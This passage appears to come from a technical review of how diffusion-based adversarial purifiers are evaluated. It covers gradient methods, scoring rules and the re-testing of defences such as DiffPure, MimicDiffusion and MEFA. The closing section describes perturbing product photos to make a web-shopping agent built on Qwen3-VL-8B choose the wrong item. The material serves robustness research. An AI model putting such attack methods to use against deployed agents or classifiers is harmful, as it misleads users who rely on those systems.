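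On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, they used votes of eight and averaged 16 runs per round.

| Purifier and classifier | Worst of 8 | Majority of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | 20.70% | 32.83% |

In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported 44.39% for DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2, ahead of 39.25% for adversarial training. Even with voting, which generally favours the defence, DiffPure scored almost 15 points below its 2022 figure and almost ten below adversarial training. Stricter scoring is therefore unlikely to explain why DiffPure lost its lead on ImageNet, though the stopping rule may have contributed.

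The paper's most destructive attack left at most 3.13% accuracy under majority vote. It makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, and *TARO* (2026), which proposes another purifier, reports that the attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to zero. But this attack limits the change by a measure of perceived similarity instead of the ℓ∞ distance. Its success shows that purifiers are vulnerable to a different kind of change, but not whether weak gradients inflated the ℓ∞ results.

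### The collapse of MimicDiffusion

MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, is a much clearer case of a defence that looked strong because of missing gradients. DiffPure and GDMP start denoising from a noisy version of the input, whereas MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. This is meant to keep the object in the final image but remove the attacker's pattern entirely. The MimicDiffusion paper reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 92.67% with WideResNet-28-10 and 92.26% with WideResNet-70-16.

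When the starting noise does not depend on the input, as in MimicDiffusion, the first term of the gradient formula for guided purification disappears. The remaining sum is then the whole gradient, and computing it requires second derivatives. Code that ignores guidance still passes some gradient back to the pixels in GDMP, through the starting image, but it passes none back in MimicDiffusion. PGD then has no usable gradient for moving the image in a harmful direction.

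Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and attacked MimicDiffusion with AutoAttack, using 128 purifications for both the gradient and the score.

| Classifier | Originally reported | Worst of 128 | Majority of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.67% | 2.73% | 25.78% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 92.26% | 4.3% | 27.73% |

Worst-case scoring contributed to the 2.73% and 4.3% figures, but it can't explain the majority-vote results. Occasional failures rarely change a vote over 128 purifications, so voting should have made the defence look better than a single purification does. Robustness still fell by about 65 points. With the larger classifier and votes of the same size, MimicDiffusion also scored lower (27.73%) than DiffPure (47.72%) and GDMP (32.81%).

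### What Theorem 3.1 proves

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect purifiers to fail. The usual argument for purification is that a diffusion model produces only natural-looking images, so it should not reproduce an adversarial one. Kassis and colleagues reply that the score network is a neural network too, and an attacker can exploit it. In Theorem 3.1, they state that an ordinary gradient attack through the purifier "optimizes the entire reverse diffusion process" and steers it towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

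The proof writes the attacker's goal in two ways. Let $M^y(u)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label for a purified image $u$, and let $p(u\,|\,x)$ be the distribution of purified images when the input is $x$. The expected probability of a wrong answer is

$$Q(x) = \int \left(1 - M^y(u)\right) p(u\,|\,x)\,du$$

Only $p$ depends on $x$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_x Q(x) = \int \left(1 - M^y(u)\right) \nabla_x\, p(u\,|\,x)\,du$$

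In this form, the classifier only supplies fixed weights, and the attacker gains by shifting the purifier's output towards images with a high weight. The gradient of $p$ is hard to compute directly. The second form avoids it by writing the purified image as a function $P(x,\xi)$ of the input and independent random numbers $\xi$:

$$\nabla_x Q(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\nabla_x M^y(P(x,\xi))\right]$$

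EOT estimates this average, and the estimate's error shrinks as the attacker adds more runs. The paper's version integrates over the whole denoising path and leads to the same result. In their conference slides, Kassis and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that attacking the purifier's output distribution is equivalent to backpropagating from the classifier.

The equality is correct under the paper's assumption that the functions are smooth, and is essentially Athalye and colleagues' 2018 justification for EOT. But the theorem's wording goes further, describing the attacker as modifying the network's parameters. An attack changes the image the score network receives, and therefore its output, but the network's weights stay fixed.

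Nothing in the proof says how large the gradient is or how far $Q$ can rise within the perturbation limit. A purifier that returns a single number can show the difference. Suppose that its output for a perturbation $\delta$ is

$$-2 + a\delta + \xi$$

where $\xi$ is standard normal noise and $a$ measures how much of the perturbation gets through. If the classifier is wrong with probability $\Phi(u)$ for an output $u$, then

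$$Q = \Phi\left(\frac{-2 + a\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Suppose the attacker can choose any $\delta$ up to 1. If $a = 0$, the purifier erases the perturbation, and the chance of an error stays at 8% whatever the attacker does. The attacker can raise it to 24% if $a = 1$ and to 92% if $a = 4$. The two forms of the gradient agree in all three cases, so the theorem applies to both a perfect purifier and a useless one. Randomised smoothing satisfies the same equality, although it has a provable guarantee against small ℓ2 perturbations.

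For the same reason, the theorem can't establish that the attack targets the diffusion model "rather than the classifier", as the paper's abstract puts it. The first form of the gradient treats the classifier as fixed weights and the second starts by differentiating it, but both give the same direction. Experiments are needed to show which part fails, and those of Chen and colleagues pointed mostly to the classifier.

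Kassis and colleagues also use the theorem to argue that DiffAttack's extra loss and DiffHammer's selection of draws are unnecessary and can even weaken an attack. But a correct gradient gives the best direction only for a very small step, and following it does not guarantee reaching the most damaging image within the limit. The proof also uses the classifier's probability as the loss. They say the result extends "intuitively" to other losses, but DiffHammer's objection was that averaging a stand-in for misclassification can lead an attacker to the wrong image.

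Their experiments are better evidence. Under majority vote on CIFAR-10, neither enhancement clearly beat the ordinary attack, and GDMP was 8.6 points more robust under DiffHammer than under the ordinary attack. On ImageNet with DeiT-S, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 42.21% under DiffAttack and 32.81% under the ordinary attack.

The worst-case scores give DiffHammer more support. DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's score to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the ordinary attack, a difference of 18 images out of 256. That gap is more than twice the standard error of the comparison, although Kassis and colleagues dismiss differences of this kind as random variation. It also fits DiffHammer's design, because concentrating on the draws that are easiest to defeat together helps an attacker who needs one failure in ten more than one who needs six. On GDMP, though, DiffHammer had no such advantage, since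 the worst-case score was 7.81% under DiffHammer and 7.03% under the ordinary attack.

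## MEFA (2026): exact gradients scored against the average prediction

The lowest scores in *DiffBreak* under the ℓ∞ limit came from counting an attack as successful if the defence failed even once. In May 2026, Du and colleagues combined exact gradients with a different scoring rule. Their framework, MEFA, purifies each finished attack image 50 times and counts the attack as successful only if the average prediction is wrong. They aimed to avoid overestimating a defence because of approximate gradients or underestimating it because of chance failures.

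### The average prediction as the target

Let $P(x)$ be the result of one random purification of image $x$, and let $f$ give the classifier's logits, its raw scores for each class. MEFA's target is the classifier

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(P(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{50}\sum_{h=1}^{50} f(P_h(x))$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest average logit. Although each purification is random, the logits averaged over all possible noise are fixed, so $F$ always gives the same output for the same image. Resubmitting an image would not help an attacker against the exact average, and would help little against a close estimate of it.

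The idea comes from *Stochastic Security*, the 2020 paper that Hill also co-wrote, on an energy-based purifier. He and his colleagues found many images whose predicted label varied when they averaged about ten purifications but was consistently correct when they averaged about 150. They argued that a chance error on such an image does not make it adversarial.

Averaging logits is similar to taking a majority vote, except that a confident error counts for more. For example, if the correct class's logit is 1 higher than a wrong class's in two purifications and 5 lower in a third, the correct class wins the vote two to one, but its average logit is 1 lower.

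The attack uses the same definition. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each purification and averages the gradients, whereas MEFA averages the logits first and computes one loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss and $H$ purifications, the gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial f(P_h(x))}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}(p - e_y)$$

Here $p$ is the vector of class probabilities computed from the average logits, and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Ordinary EOT would use each purification's own probabilities instead of $p$, so it would give little weight to purifications that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence. MEFA applies the same $p - e_y$ to all purifications.

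### Separating the attack from the score

Du and colleagues save the attacked images and score them in a separate program, so a tester can change the number of purifications or repeat the scoring without running the attack again. This saves computing time, because attacking one image took 13 minutes on the energy-based purifier, while scoring it took 27 seconds. Separate scoring also uses fresh noise, so the result doesn't benefit from lucky noise draws during the attack.

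The main tests used 510 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and 100 ImageNet images with two classifiers. Each attack averaged over 20 purifications in each round and ran for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. The team scored the image from the last round for plain PGD and the image with the highest loss for APGD.

MEFA computed the gradients with checkpointing and kept the intermediate images and noise in the computer's main memory, so the CIFAR-10 attacks could run on graphics cards with 12 GB. Where ordinary backpropagation also fit in memory, the two methods' gradients agreed to within about a millionth. A complete CIFAR-10 experiment on DiffPure still took nine days.

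The team ran three trials on the same 60 images to measure how much purification noise affects the score. With one purification per image, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50, it was 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%, so the standard deviation between trials fell from 5.4 points to 1.7.

This noise matters less in a larger test. If it shrinks with the square root of the number of images, a standard deviation of 5.4 points on 60 images becomes about 1.8 on 510. Extra purifications also don't remove the effect of which images were chosen. With 50 purifications, the three trials averaged almost 57%, about 15 points above DiffPure's score on the full set of 510. That difference is larger than chance would usually produce and much larger than the differences between trials.

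### Results on diffusion purifiers

The table gives robust accuracy under exact gradients, using APGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and PGD with a limit of 4/255 on ImageNet. The DDPM purifier denoises in discrete steps instead of solving DiffPure's continuous equation.

| System | Clean accuracy, average of 50 | Robust, one purification | Robust, average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
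| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 93.33% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| DDPM purifier, CIFAR-10 | 92.94% | 40.20% | 35.29% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.00% | 24.00% | 22.00% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 81.00% | 33.00% | 34.00% |

With one purification, DiffPure's 45.69% is close to both Lee and Kim's 46.84% for the same type of classifier and *ADBM*'s 45.83% for a larger one. MEFA therefore largely confirms the earlier figure of about 45%. The ImageNet results are less precise, with standard errors of four to five points, but the ResNet-50 result is still far below the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues published.

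Averaging 50 predictions raised DiffPure's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four points but lowered its robust accuracy by three. Both changes occur because averaging usually makes the classifier consistently right on images it labels correctly in most purifications, and consistently wrong on images it mislabels in most. The fall in robust accuracy shows that the attack had caused the classifier to mislabel many images in more than half of their purifications.

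Du and colleagues ran a second set of attacks to isolate the effect of the gradient. They compared PGD using exact gradients with PGD using BPDA's identity approximation, keeping the images, scoring and number of purifications per round the same.

| Purifier, CIFAR-10 | BPDA, one purification | BPDA, average of 50 | Exact, one purification | Exact, average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 80.39% | 86.08% | 43.53% | 41.76% |
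| DDPM purifier | 70.98% | 76.47% | 41.56% | 35.48% |

Exact gradients lowered accuracy by 44 points on DiffPure and 41 on the DDPM purifier with average scoring, and by 37 and 29 points with a single purification. Averaging raised the scores under BPDA and lowered them under exact gradients, so most of the images that BPDA caused to be misclassified in some purification runs were still classified correctly in most runs. A single-purification score therefore understates BPDA's weakness.

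The attacks were less effective when the limit applied to the overall (ℓ2) length of the change. At a limit of 0.5, DiffPure kept 70.00% accuracy with one purification and 77.65% with the average prediction from 50. Du and colleagues describe their ℓ2 attacks as the strongest yet, but Kang and colleagues had reported that DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 64.06% with the same type of classifier and the same limit. The two groups scored their attacks differently, so the lower figure does not prove that DiffAttack was stronger.

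### Re-scoring the earlier attacks

Du and colleagues also re-ran three earlier attacks on DiffPure and scored the images with their own program. The first column below gives earlier figures. The adjoint method's figure comes from Lee and Kim because they also used PGD.

| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Earlier figure | Re-scored, one purification | Re-scored, average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint gradient | 74.38% | 88.33% | 91.67% |
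| Surrogate gradient | 46.84% | 50.39% | 50.59% |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| MEFA, exact gradient | none | 45.69% | 42.75% |

The paper reports that MEFA is almost 19 points stronger than DiffAttack when predictions are averaged over several purifications. With one purification per image, the lead is just under ten points, so about half of the 19 comes from averaging. Averaging raised the system's accuracy under DiffAttack by six points and lowered it under MEFA by three, which suggests that many of DiffAttack's successful images fooled the system in only a minority of purifications.

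The 91.67% accuracy under the adjoint attack is harder to accept. Du and colleagues give the sample size as 100, but 91.67% of 100 images is not a whole number. It fits 55 images out of 60, and the clean accuracy of 93.33% fits 56 out of 60. If the sample was 60 images, the attack lowered the number of correct answers by only one. The scoring rule cannot explain this, because accuracy was also 88.33% with one purification, 14 points above Lee and Kim's figure for the same kind of attack. The re-run may have been set up less effectively than the original, so it is poor evidence of how much Nie and colleagues overestimated robustness by using adjoint gradients.

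In the surrogate comparison, clean accuracy with one purification was only 80.00%, compared with 89.00% in the main test. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the surrogate's shorter denoising chain, which suggests that they scored the images on a shortened defence. Lee and Kim used the short chain only to make the attack and scored it on the full defence. The eight-point gap between the surrogate and exact gradients is therefore less reliable than the gaps of four to five points reported in *ADBM* and by Kassis and colleagues.

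The surrogate attack took about four minutes per image, compared with 18 for MEFA. The adjoint attack took 23 minutes on the same hardware, which made it slower than checkpointing, and it was also less accurate.

### What DiffAttack computes

DiffAttack is evidence about exact gradients only if its code computes them, and published accounts disagree on whether it does. In the DiffAttack paper, Kang and colleagues describe backpropagating one step at a time by the chain rule, which would make the gradient exact. Kassis and colleagues list DiffAttack among the methods that use checkpointing for full gradients, but add that it kept the adjoint method for DiffPure. Du and colleagues agree about DiffPure and say that DiffAttack does not compute a full gradient for DDPM purifiers either, because it uses its extra loss to approximate the effect of the chain rule.

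MEFA's argument about DDPM purifiers is weak. The DiffAttack code it prints for this case recomputes a noisy image, multiplies it by the incoming gradient, adds up the products and differentiates the sum. This gives the exact derivative of that step, and checkpointing uses the same calculation. Adding a second loss changes what the attacker tries to maximise, but the derivative of the combined loss can still be exact.

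For DiffPure, the printed code differentiates the whole model, so the result depends on which solver the model uses. If both teams are right that it was the adjoint solver, DiffAttack's 46.88% isn't evidence about exact gradients, and the fall from 70.64% would have to come from the extra loss, the longer optimisation or the scoring. The re-run results fit this account poorly. The adjoint attack left 88.33% accuracy and DiffAttack left 55.49%, a gap of about 33 points, but cutting the weight of the extra loss to a tenth had weakened DiffAttack by only eight points in its original tests.

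The case that exact gradients lower DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 45% does not depend on this question, because Chen and colleagues and *ADBM* measured 44% to 46% with checkpointing and an ordinary loss.

### Counting the first failure

Du and colleagues warn against saving the first image that fools the defence and reporting it as a success. In their example attack on one image, the loss levelled off after about 20 rounds, and the first version to fool the defence had a much lower loss than later ones. Such an image is near the boundary between two classes, so the next purification can easily restore the correct label.

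Suppose that an image fails in 5% of purifications and, for simplicity, that the attack never makes it any worse. A tester who checks it once per round has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 rounds:

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

If the tester instead purifies the finished image ten more times, the chance of at least one failure is 40%, which is the correct figure for an attacker with ten attempts. Averaging the predictions over 50 purifications would almost certainly give the correct label, unless the few errors were extremely confident. Counting the first failure is much harsher than even a worst-case score because it gives the attacker a new set of attempts in every round.

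Kassis and colleagues ended each attack at its first success, which goes against this warning. Stopping early is useful because it frees the graphics card for the next image.

They justify the worst-case score by saying that attackers can resubmit an image. But they also say that attackers would prepare their images offline, because purification is too slow for anything else. When an image defeats the attacker's own copy of the defence, it does so under random noise that the real system will not draw again. Only attempts made by submitting the finished image to the real system should count.

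The stopping rule matters less when each vote includes many copies, because a few unlucky purifications rarely change the result. With 128 copies per vote, Kassis and colleagues measured 47.72% for DiffPure, compared with 42.75% in MEFA. They used a larger classifier and 256 images, and a five-point gap could be due to chance with samples of these sizes. The two papers' results for DiffPure are therefore roughly consistent when the system combines many purifications, although their headline figures, 17.19% and 42.75%, look incompatible.

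Stopping at the first success can also make an attack look weaker when someone re-scores the images, because the attacker never pushes them further past the boundary. Continuing the attack, as Kang and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the score is still biased if the tester counts an earlier failure as a success.

### An energy-based purifier and its second derivatives

The largest fall in the MEFA paper was for the purifier from *Stochastic Security*. It uses an energy-based model, a neural network $U$ that assigns each image a single number, called its energy, which is lower for more natural-looking images. The purifier repeatedly moves the image towards lower energy and adds a little noise:

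$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla U(x_k) + \eta z_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $z_k$ is Gaussian noise. The 2020 version used 1,500 of these steps, because 100 or fewer gave almost no protection. It kept 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT, averaged over 150 purifications.

An exact attack has to differentiate every step. Each step already contains the gradient of $U$, so its derivative involves second derivatives:

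$$\frac{\partial x_{k+1}}{\partial x_k} = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla^2 U(x_k)$$

The original network used leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines, with a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0.05 for negative ones. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and its second derivatives are zero except where the pieces meet. The formula above then reduces to the identity, $I$, and so does the product over all 1,500 steps. The exact gradient therefore equals BPDA's identity stand-in, although the purifier is far from an identity function.

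The derivative can miss a jump in a purifier's output. Suppose a purifier acts on one number, and each step adds 0.1 to a positive number and subtracts 0.1 from a negative one. The slope is 1 on both sides of zero, but a step moves 0.01 to 0.11 and −0.01 to −0.11, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.22. An attacker who could push the input across zero would change the output a great deal, but couldn't tell this from the derivative. If we replace the sign of $x$ with the smooth function $x/\sqrt{x^2 + 0.01^2}$, the slope at 0.01 rises to about 4.5 and the attacker can detect the boundary nearby.

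Du and colleagues made a similar change to the purifier. They trained a new energy-based model with the same structure but a smooth activation function:

$$0.51x + 0.49\sqrt{x^2 + 0.01^2} - 0.0049$$

This is close to two straight lines, with slopes of 0.02 and 1, joined by a rounded corner. Its second derivative is 49 at $x = 0$ and less than 0.05 when $|x| > 0.1$.

The smooth purifier kept 49.80% accuracy under BPDA but only 6.08% under exact gradients, with the same averaging over 50 purifications. Under BPDA, the smooth version was about as robust as the original, so changing the activation function had not made the defence much weaker. The 44-point difference is strong evidence that BPDA had missed most of the smooth purifier's weakness.

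The figures of 54.9% and 6.08% are often compared, but they come from two different models. When Du and colleagues re-tested the original model with BPDA, it scored 53.50%. They did not report attacking it with images or gradients from the smooth version, the natural test of whether it shares the weakness. It probably does, because the two models are so similar, but the exact-gradient result does not establish this.

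They also suggest that leaky ReLU hinders the attack because its slope of 0.05 shrinks the gradient to about three ten-millionths of its original size after five layers. This cannot be the main reason, because the attack succeeded on the smooth function, which has an even smaller slope, 0.02, for most negative inputs.

Diffusion purifiers mostly avoid this problem. Their steps use the network's output instead of its gradient, so an attacker needs only first derivatives. The diffusion networks in these tests also use a smooth activation function, SiLU. For the energy-based purifier, a correct derivative of the real defence can be as uninformative as a crude substitute, so exact gradients don't guarantee a strong attack on every purifier.

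### How DiffPure compares with adversarial training today

In 2022, DiffPure appeared to be about five points more robust than the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design. Adversarial training has improved since then. The table compares MEFA's result for DiffPure with results from RobustBench, the public ranking, as of April 2026. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

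| Defence | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained model | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best adversarially trained model of DiffPure's classifier type | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| Mądry and colleagues' model | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| DiffPure, average of 50 | WideResNet-28-10 | 93.33% | 42.75% |

DiffPure's robust accuracy is 25 points below that of the best model with the same type of classifier and 31 points below that of the best model overall. It is about the same as that of the model Mądry and colleagues published when they established PGD training. The ranking uses AutoAttack on the full test set, while MEFA used APGD on 510 images, but neither difference could plausibly explain a 25-point gap.

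Averaging 50 purifications gives DiffPure slightly higher clean accuracy than the best model of its classifier type, but each prediction then takes about 5,000 runs of the diffusion network. An adversarially trained classifier needs one run of its own network.

The leading adversarially trained models also use synthetic images. The highest-ranked model trained on 300 million, the best WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million, and another entry reached 70.69% using 50 million from improved diffusion models. So far, diffusion models have helped more on this benchmark by generating training images than by purifying attacked ones.

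## How purifiers published in 2025 and 2026 were tested

By 2025, researchers could test a new purifier with surrogate gradients, exact gradients from checkpointing, or DiffHammer. Three papers each tested a new purifier for image classifiers with a version of Lee and Kim's test. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreqPure, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SSNI. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) proposed a purifier that adds much more noise than DiffPure.

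Two later papers applied purification to tasks other than image classification. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) used a purification method called DGAP to protect detectors of fake speech. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested existing purifiers on the inputs to an AI agent that reads web pages.

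The table gives each paper's main test against an attacker who knew the defence. The first four rows are for CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Defence | Gradient | Rounds | Runs per round | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqPure (May 2025) | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | Accuracy, 512 images | 59.39% |
| SSNI on DiffPure (June 2025) | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | Accuracy, 512 images | 48.63% |
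| SSNI on Lee and Kim's purifier (June 2025) | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | Accuracy, 512 images | 56.45% |
| NADD (January 2026) | Exact | 200 | 20 | Accuracy, 512 images | 59.52% |
| DGAP, audio (October 2026) | BPDA | 20 | 8 | Equal error rate, 240 clips (lower is better) | 25.00% and 13.33% on two detectors |
| Divide-and-Conquer, web pages (November 2026) | Exact | 60 | 2 | Accuracy, 60 pages | 57.5% |

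None of the three image papers used worst-case scoring for these results. Even by their reported results, FreqPure and NADD are about eight points less robust than the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10.

### Three attacks, three different scores

The image papers also ran BPDA and AutoAttack, which gave much higher figures for the same defences.

| Defence, CIFAR-10 | BPDA with EOT | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
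|---|---|---|---|
| SSNI on DiffPure | 82.10% | 66.94% | 48.63% |
| SSNI on Lee and Kim's purifier | 87.30% | 72.27% | 56.45% |
| FreqPure | 89.07% | 77.35% | 59.39% |
| NADD | 85.24% | 71.09% | 59.52% |

Accuracy was 26 to 33 points higher under BPDA than under PGD. BPDA's ranking of defences is no more reliable than its accuracy figures. FreqPure's closest rival under BPDA was MimicDiffusion, at 88.43%, but Kassis and colleagues reduced MimicDiffusion's accuracy, measured by majority vote, to about 26% after restoring its missing gradients.

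Two of the papers base important claims on AutoAttack. Nguyen and colleagues claim a record robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet, at a limit of 4/255, using AutoAttack alone. On CIFAR-10, NADD's robust accuracy was almost 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the ImageNet figure could also fall under PGD. Pei and colleagues used AutoAttack to show that both parts of FreqPure help. Robust accuracy was 71.68% without either part, 77.35% with the first alone and 77.35% with both. A stronger attack might change the measured contribution of each part.

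### What the surrogate results support

SSNI chooses a noise level for each image instead of using one level for all. It measures the length of the score, the diffusion model's estimate of the direction towards more probable images, averaged over several low noise levels. Attacked images tend to have longer scores than clean ones. If $s$ is this length and $\mu$ its average for clean images, the noise level is

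$$t(x) = \frac{t^* + b}{1 + e^{-(s-\mu)/\tau}}$$

Here $t^*$ is DiffPure's usual noise level, and $b$ and $\tau$ are settings. An image whose score has a typical norm for clean images gets half the maximum noise, and one whose score has a much larger norm gets nearly all of it. An attacker therefore benefits from keeping the norm small as well as from fooling the classifier. If the purifier rounds the noise level to a whole number of steps, the attacker can't use the gradient to learn how to keep the norm small.

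Adding SSNI raised DiffPure's clean accuracy by 3.6 points but its robust accuracy by only 0.65 points, about the same as the spread between runs. GDMP's robust accuracy rose more, from 36.72% to 40.95%, but the attack on it seems to have been weak. Lee and Kim had reduced GDMP's robust accuracy to 24.06% using the same kind of gradient and the same number of rounds and runs.

FreqPure splits each image into frequencies, from low ones that carry broad shapes to high ones that carry fine detail. Pei and colleagues found that attacks damage the low frequencies least, so at every denoising step FreqPure copies the strength of the low frequencies from the input image. It also keeps their phase, which encodes where shapes lie, within a fixed distance of the input image's phase.

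The attacked image therefore enters the computation at every step, as it does in GDMP, and a surrogate that left out those extra gradient paths would make the defence look stronger. Pei and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that computing gradients accurately and quickly is still difficult, which makes defences like theirs hard to evaluate.

On ImageNet, FreqPure's reported accuracy is 59.77% under 20 rounds of PGD at a limit of 4/255. In the same comparison, an adversarially trained classifier reaches 39.11% and DiffPure reaches 40.63% to 48.24%, depending on its noise level. Sun and colleagues measured 30.34% for DiffPure with 20 rounds, and Du and colleagues measured 24% with 50 rounds of exact gradients and one purification. Differences in setup may explain part of that spread, but FreqPure's ImageNet result needs a test with more rounds and exact gradients before readers can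 rely on it.

NADD also feeds the input back in. Its update simplifies to a weighted average:

$$x_i = (1-w_i)\,S(x_{i+1}) + w_i\,(x_a + u)$$

$S$ is an ordinary denoising step, $x_a$ is the input image and $u$ is a random displacement whose length stays between two limits. The weight $w_i$ shrinks as the noise falls and reaches zero before the end. When Nguyen and colleagues left the correction on until the last step, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the purifier copied the perturbation back into the image.

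The chain has at most 38 steps, which is short enough to compute the full gradient, according to the paper. That makes 59.52% the best-supported of the three image results, although the paper includes no test of it by an outside team. The figures for earlier purifiers come from other papers, some of which used surrogate gradients. If attacks with exact gradients are stronger, the comparison puts NADD at a disadvantage.

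### Why the identity is a poor stand-in

In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributed BPDA's failure on diffusion purifiers to the fact that these purifiers greatly change even clean images, so the identity function approximates them poorly.

This explanation needs one more step, because BPDA replaces the purifier's derivative rather than its output. Write the purifier as $P(x) = x + r(x)$, where $r(x)$ is the change it makes, and let $g$ be the classifier's gradient at the purified image. The exact gradient is

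$$\nabla_x L = g + \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} g$$

BPDA keeps only the first term, so it fails when $r$ varies with $x$. A purifier that added the same bold pattern to every image would change clean images a great deal, but BPDA would still be exact. Yuezhang and Wei found that, with fixed noise, purification shrank the differences between nearby images to about a quarter of their size, so for typical directions the second term must cancel most of the first. Even cancellation would preserve the signs of the gradient and leave PGD unaffected, so the damage must come from cancelling some parts of the gradient more than others.

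The July 2026 study also measured how the choice of gradient affected attacks on other purifiers. It used a three-step surrogate to generate attacks on ImageNet-style photographs, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and then tested the finished images on those purifiers. When the backward pass treated the surrogate as the identity, 15.8% of the images fooled DiffPure, compared with 63.6% when it used the surrogate's own gradient. The gap was much smaller for a simple averaging filter, at 77.6% and 94.2%.

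This matches Du and colleagues' direct attacks on DiffPure, in which BPDA left 80% to 86% robust accuracy and exact gradients about half that.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also ran DiffHammer and an attack from DiffBreak through the same surrogate. DiffHammer fooled DiffPure on 47.2% of images and the DiffBreak attack did so on 53.0%, both less often than plain PGD with EOT. The DiffBreak figure is not directly comparable because that attack used a different kind of limit.

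Under plain PGD through the surrogate, SSNI kept the correct label on only 8.8% of images, compared with 36.4% for DiffPure, although the attacker never used SSNI's gradient or its rule for choosing the noise. Sun and colleagues had reported the opposite order on ImageNet, where DiffPure scored 33.66% with SSNI and 30.34% without it. The two teams configured the purifiers separately, so it's unclear which result is representative. One possible explanation for SSNI's low score is that it treats images with small perturbations as clean and adds too little noise to them.

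### An audio purifier tested with BPDA

DGAP is the only defence in the first table whose main result against an informed attacker comes from a BPDA attack. It purifies a speech clip lightly and checks how far the detector's score moves. If the score moves a lot, DGAP treats the clip as attacked and purifies it strongly. Otherwise, it sends the original clip to the detector.

Kayhan and Yan measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fake speech as often as it rejects real speech. Against an attacker who didn't know about DGAP, the rate was 4.25% for the AASIST detector and 4.33% for RawGAT-ST. Against BPDA with EOT, it rose to 25.00% for AASIST and 13.33% for RawGAT-ST. They chose BPDA because backpropagating through the purifier would have taken too much computation.

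BPDA is less unsuitable here than it is for DiffPure, because when the gate lets a clip through, the defence is the identity and the gradient is exact. The attack exploited this by evading the gate, which flagged only about a third of the attacked clips, compared with over 90% when the attacker was unaware of the gate.

BPDA gives a poor gradient for flagged clips and doesn't directly guide the attack to stay under the gate's threshold. An attacker could add the change in the score to the loss, which would require a gradient through the light purification. A better gradient might do further damage, as might the additional rounds or runs that Kayhan and Yan warn about.

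Their claim that DGAP remains effective against an informed attacker is therefore untested against the kind of gradient that has worked best on diffusion purifiers, though it may still be true. DGAP's lead over a version of DiffPure was also very small. In a test with 120 fake and 120 real clips, it was equivalent to one clip of each kind on RawGAT-ST and two on AASIST. On AASIST, rounding the audio values did better than both methods, with an error rate of 16.67%.

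### Exact gradients for a web-reading agent

Lin and colleagues built their agent on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that reads images and text. The agent sees a shop page with five products and must choose the one requested. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent pick it. Changes of this size are visible, but people could still recognise the products.

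Divide-and-Conquer, a purifier that adds more noise to the regions a model attends to, has a headline accuracy of 87.5%, measured against the worst attack by an attacker who knows the model but not the purifier. When the attacker also knew the purifier and used checkpointing to compute exact gradients, accuracy fell to 57.5%. Between the same two settings, the accuracy of a simpler purifier with one fixed noise level fell from 85.0% to 50.8%.

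The attack averaged over only two noise draws per round, but this seems to have mattered little. A follow-up test with eight draws left the simpler purifier's accuracy unchanged and lowered Divide-and-Conquer's by 2.5 points. The number of rounds mattered more. On 20 pages, increasing the rounds from 60 to 180 and adding a restart lowered the simpler purifier's accuracy from 95.0% to 80.0%, so the 60-round attack had not found the worst perturbations.

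That check is hard to compare with the main result, because its starting figure of 95.0% is far above the 50.8% measured on all 60 pages. The main score uses the worst result from several perturbations of each page, which may explain some of the difference. Lin and colleagues describe their figures for informed attackers as upper bounds on robust accuracy.

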